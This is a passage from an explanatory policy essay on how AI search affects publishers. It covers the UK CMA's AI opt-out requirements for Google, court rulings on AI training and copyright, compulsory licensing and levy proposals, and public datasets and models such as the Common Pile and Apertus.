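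Publishers can refuse both grounding and training. The CMA added control over fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, after publishers warned that Google could otherwise use their text that way. Google must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how often people see and click on their pages in AI features. It doesn't have to remove text that its models have already learned from, and it may still get a publisher's pages from open-source datasets.

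Google told the CMA that publishers might allow grounding to keep their visitors but refuse the training that makes the products possible. It called this free-riding. Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could see and block each one. The CMA judged that separate crawlers would be about as effective as the new controls but less proportionate.

The opt-out requirement doesn't oblige Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects it to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, and says it will consider further measures if needed to ensure a fair exchange of value. But Agarwal and Sen point out that a publisher who opts out still loses visitors if Google writes the summary from other pages.

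Their figures suggest why it is hard for a site to opt out alone. Suppose ten similar sites compete for 100 searches, and Google can write an adequate summary from a single page. Without a summary, people make 62 clicks, or 6.2 per site. With one, they make 37, about 3 of them on links inside the summary.

| Who opts out | Clicks for each site still in | Clicks for each site that left |
|---|---|---|
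| **Nobody** | 3.7 | – |
| **One site** | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| **Nine sites** | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| **All ten** | – | 6.2 |

All ten sites do much better if they all leave. But any one of them can then gain slightly by returning, which brings the summary back for everyone and gives the returning site all the clicks from it. With fewer than ten sites in this example, a site no longer gains by returning. A few specialist publishers might therefore stay out together, though competition law limits what rivals can agree. For the question about deposits, the government's own page would remain available, so the summary would still appear.

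Google is offering the opt-out worldwide, according to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (2026) reports that the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July asking whether anyone will use it, with answers due by August 28.

The Commission had already opened a formal competition investigation in December 2025. DW reported that the Commission would examine whether Google pays publishers too little, imposes unfair terms on those who want to keep their content out of AI summaries, or puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage. The investigation has no legal deadline. On October 29, 2026, five French publishers' groups added a complaint about the launch of AI Overviews and AI Mode in France that July. They haven't published the complaint, and their statement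 gives no traffic figures. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the Commission could fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

A French press association has asked the national competition authority to order Google to pay for AI Overviews, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the United States, antitrust claims have so far failed. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed those brought by Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns The Verge, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

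Agarwal and Sen suggest changing the results page, for example by making links to sources much more prominent. Regulators could also require Google to move the summary down the page, where it had no measurable effect on clicks in their experiment. This would probably inconvenience users little and, unlike a payment, would bring back readers who might subscribe or donate. It would not bring back people who ask a chatbot instead of Google.

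### What the courts have decided

Copyright gives some owners a stronger claim, but courts have disagreed about AI.

| Case | Court and date | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| **Thomson Reuters v. Ross** | US trial court, February 2025 | Training a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries was not fair use |
| **Bartz v. Anthropic** | US trial court, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not |
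| **Kadrey v. Meta** | US trial court, June 2025 | Training was fair use on the evidence these authors presented |
| **Getty Images v. Stability AI** | High Court, London, November 2025 | An image model that doesn't store the pictures is not itself an infringing copy |
| **GEMA v. OpenAI** | Regional court, Munich, November 2025 | Memorized song lyrics inside a model are copies, and producing them for users also infringes |

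The American judges differed mainly over what counts as harm to the market for the original. Ross had used the summaries to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. LegalTech Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup ROSS Infringed Westlaw's Copyrights* (2025) reports that the court found Ross had infringed 2,243 of them. Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) explains that Ross's tool didn't generate text, so the case is an uncertain guide to those about chatbots. The judge in Meta's case thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books. He said that companies would often need permission for training, but that these authors had offered almost no evidence of such harm.

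Agarwal and Sen's experiment provides the kind of evidence that was missing there, because it shows people reading an AI answer instead of visiting the source. But it concerns summaries written from current pages, so a judge could accept it in a case about grounding and still find that training is fair use.

European law may also treat the two processes differently. The Hungarian publisher Like Company says that Google's chatbot reproduced parts of its articles without permission or payment, and the EU's top court heard the case in March 2026 (Courthouse News). On November 3, the court's Advocate General, whose advice doesn't bind the judges, concluded that a chatbot that fetches press articles in real time may infringe publishers' rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

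Those rights come from a 2019 EU directive that gives press publishers two years of control over online services' use of their articles. In May 2026 the same court considered an Italian system in which a regulator helps settle what platforms such as Meta owe publishers. The copyright scholar Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, stresses that the court's approval came with caveats. The European Publishers Council (2026), in *EPC Welcomes Landmark CJEU Ruling Protecting Publishers' Rights Against Tech Giants*, takes the ruling to mean that countries can require fair payment.

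### Why facts stay free

Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts but not the facts themselves, which have no author. In the leading American case, from 1991, a rival publisher, Feist, had copied 1,309 listings from a Kansas telephone company's directory, including four that the company had made up to catch copiers. The Supreme Court ruled that Feist could do this, however much work the company had put into collecting the names and numbers. If collecting a fact gave someone ownership of it, the first newspaper to report an election result could charge every other paper for repeating it.

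An original selection or arrangement of facts can have some copyright protection. This is why Britannica's complaint emphasizes that Perplexity listed nine mysterious disappearances in the encyclopedia's own order. If Perplexity named the same people in another order and added a tenth, Britannica would have a much weaker claim. The European press right doesn't cover bare facts or very short extracts.

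The sources that assistants rely on for settled knowledge are therefore often the ones with the weakest claims. A charity that explains the three-month deadline owns its wording but not the fact of the deadline. Wikipedia and the US government already let anyone reuse their text. People who post repair tips on a forum own their posts but have rarely registered them, and Americans must register a work before they can sue over it. A novelist has a stronger claim because a paraphrase is a poor substitute for a novel, but novels are little help in answering a tenant's question.

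According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page that follows AI copyright suits, the judges in Ross's appeal have to consider whether a short quotation or paraphrase of a court's ruling can be copyrighted at all. They heard arguments on June 11, 2026, the first time a federal appeals court had heard arguments on fair use and AI training. If they decide it can't be, anyone may copy Westlaw's shortest and most accurate summaries, since there are only a few accurate ways to state a legal rule in a sentence.

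### One license for every work

Under a compulsory license, copyright owners can't refuse a use but have a right to payment for it. Radio-style online music services in the United States work this way. They pay a rate that government-appointed judges set, and a nonprofit body passes the money to performers and record companies.

An Indian government committee proposed something similar for AI in a December 2025 working paper, *One Nation, One License, One Payment*.

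1. Developers could train on any copyrighted work that they had lawful access to, so a paywall would still count. Owners couldn't opt out.
2. A developer would owe royalties once it started earning money from the system, as a percentage of its worldwide revenue from it.
3. A committee appointed by the government would set the percentage, and courts could review it.
4. A single nonprofit body would collect the money and pass it to copyright societies and other owners who registered their works.

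The committee also wanted developers to pay for models they had already trained. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and preferred to let developers mine text freely unless owners opted out.

The proposal has advantages for small sources. The charity wouldn't need a lawyer, a threat to withdraw or proof that an answer had copied its sentences, because developers would owe the royalty for training on its prose. Small developers would pay the same percentage as large ones, and a university that gave its model away would pay nothing.

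The proposal's weakness is that owners lose any say over who uses their work. Charging on worldwide revenue would also be hard to extend to many countries, since 50 countries taking 1% each would take half of a company's revenue. Countries could avoid this by charging only on sales to their own residents, but then those with the fewest paying users would collect the least.

Dividing the money is harder than collecting it. One percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion would be $130 million. Split equally among 100 million registered works, that would be $1.30 per work, probably less than the cost of processing the payment. Equal shares would also reward anyone who registered thousands of AI-written pages. Payments based on sales or traffic would go mostly to large publishers, and payments based on contribution would face the difficulties with Shapley's method.

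Tests may be able to measure how much each type of work contributes to a model. The National Library of Norway and its partners trained Norwegian models with and without different kinds of copyrighted text. Books and newspapers improved the models' results, while fiction may have made them slightly worse. A pool could use such tests to set the share for newspapers or textbooks, but novelists would object to a formula that gave their work a negative value. Someone would also still have to divide each share among individual writers.

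Britain's public lending right, which samples library loans and caps payments, could be a model for a more modest approach. To pay for grounding, an auditor could sample a few million answers, count how often the assistants used each site's pages, and pay each site up to a fixed limit. The auditor would need access to the companies' records, and several sites would still be paid for the same fact, but the cap would stop one large publisher or spammer from taking most of the money.

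A levy avoids the problem by not trying to match payments to past works. The Dutch copyright scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed that AI companies pay into the social and cultural funds of authors' collecting societies, which would spend the money on human creators. Many European countries set a precedent by putting charges on blank tapes, and later on phones, to compensate for private copying. A fund could pay the charity to publish dispute outcomes that no advertiser would support. It would best fit Arrow's view that markets won't pay for enough new knowledge. But the people who run the fund might favor established organizations or, if a government controls it, avoid funding newspapers that criticize the government.

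### Public data and public models

Other proposals aim to make people less dependent on AI companies. The simplest is to build good collections of text that anyone may use. In 2025 the nonprofit EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. A small model they trained on it roughly matched Meta's 2023 Llama models of the same size. Such a collection can therefore be used to train a useful model, though not one near today's best.

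Libraries hold much of what is missing. In June 2025, Harvard's law library released 983,004 public-domain books that had been scanned years earlier for Google Books. The books contain about 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. OpenAI and Microsoft helped pay for the work, which benefits them as well as everyone else.

Common Crawl's free archive of web pages was used to train at least 30 of the 47 language models that the researcher Stefan Baack examined for Mozilla, and it supplied most of the text for OpenAI's GPT-3. One family foundation provided nearly all of Common Crawl's funding for most of its history, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each in 2023. This very cheap public dataset supported an industry that now earns billions and was not required to contribute anything in return.

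Switzerland has built a public model, Apertus. Its two federal technology institutes and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025, with its parameters, training methods and the means to rebuild its training data. The researchers left out text from sites that had blocked AI crawlers, even where an older archive still contained it. They estimated that the larger version could be trained in about 90 days on 4,096 processors. That is nearly nine million processor-hours, which would cost around $18 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, before salaries and failed attempts. Swisscom, the national telephone company, offered the model to business customers, and a nonprofit project called the Public AI Inference Utility gave the public free access. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models at release, and the gap will widen unless the institutes keep training new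 versions.

Vincent and Pham call for "public inference infrastructure", publicly supported computers that run models for people, so that this kind of access would continue if a company ended its subsidy. The cost looks manageable for simple questions. Suppose a country has 10 million adults who each ask three questions a day, and each answer requires the model to read and write a total of 10,000 tokens at 50 cents per million. An answer then costs half a cent, and the service costs about $55 million a year, or $5.50 per adult, compared with more than $40 per resident for American public libraries. Agents that work for hours would cost far more, so a public service would probably have to limit them.

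Vincent and Pham also want rules or company policies that let people export and share their data. A programmer could then send the record of a fixed bug to a public archive, much as programmers used to post answers on Stack Overflow. The obstacle is privacy, because such a record may contain an employer's code, and a tenant's chat may contain the landlord's letter and a bank balance. People would have to remove those details themselves or trust software to do it, and many wouldn't bother without a reward.

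A public assistant would address the worry about control, since no company could raise its price. But it would do little for the sources, because a tenant who gets the answer from a government-funded model has no more reason to visit the charity's website than one who gets it from ChatGPT.

### Would payment favor the largest?

The main objection to making AI companies pay is that it would benefit the biggest publishers and the biggest AI companies. Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing could concentrate money and visibility among publishers who are already powerful, and could leave publishers financially dependent on Google. Among AI developers, OpenAI can afford a deal like News Corp's, but a new company or a university can't. If every developer needed permission for every page, today's leaders might never face a new competitor. Huang and Siddarth had the same doubt about stricter copyright.

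Payment schemes could also reduce free reuse. Researchers, archives and makers of search tools for the blind all copy web pages in bulk, and a site that starts charging for crawls may not make exceptions for them. Volunteers might be less willing to release their work under an open license when others are getting paid.

The objection is strong against private deals but fairly weak against a revenue-based license that caps what each source can receive. Under such a license, a startup with little income would owe little, and the charity would qualify on the same terms as The Wall Street Journal. Lawmakers could also exempt noncommercial copying, but a company might then get its data from a noncommercial partner. The CMA's exception for open-source datasets could let Google do something similar.

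How sources are paid also affects how much free users can ask. Advertising earns ChatGPT about $1 a year per weekly user. If a company had to pay a tenth of a cent to each of five pages behind every answer, about four answers a week would use up everything a typical free user brings in. The company would then have a reason to offer free users fewer answers, or to answer from training without looking anything up. Paying sources a percentage of revenue avoids this problem, because an answer that earns nothing adds nothing to what the company owes. Most of the money would come from the subscribers and advertisers who already pay for everyone else, and it would also have to cover the sources behind free answers.
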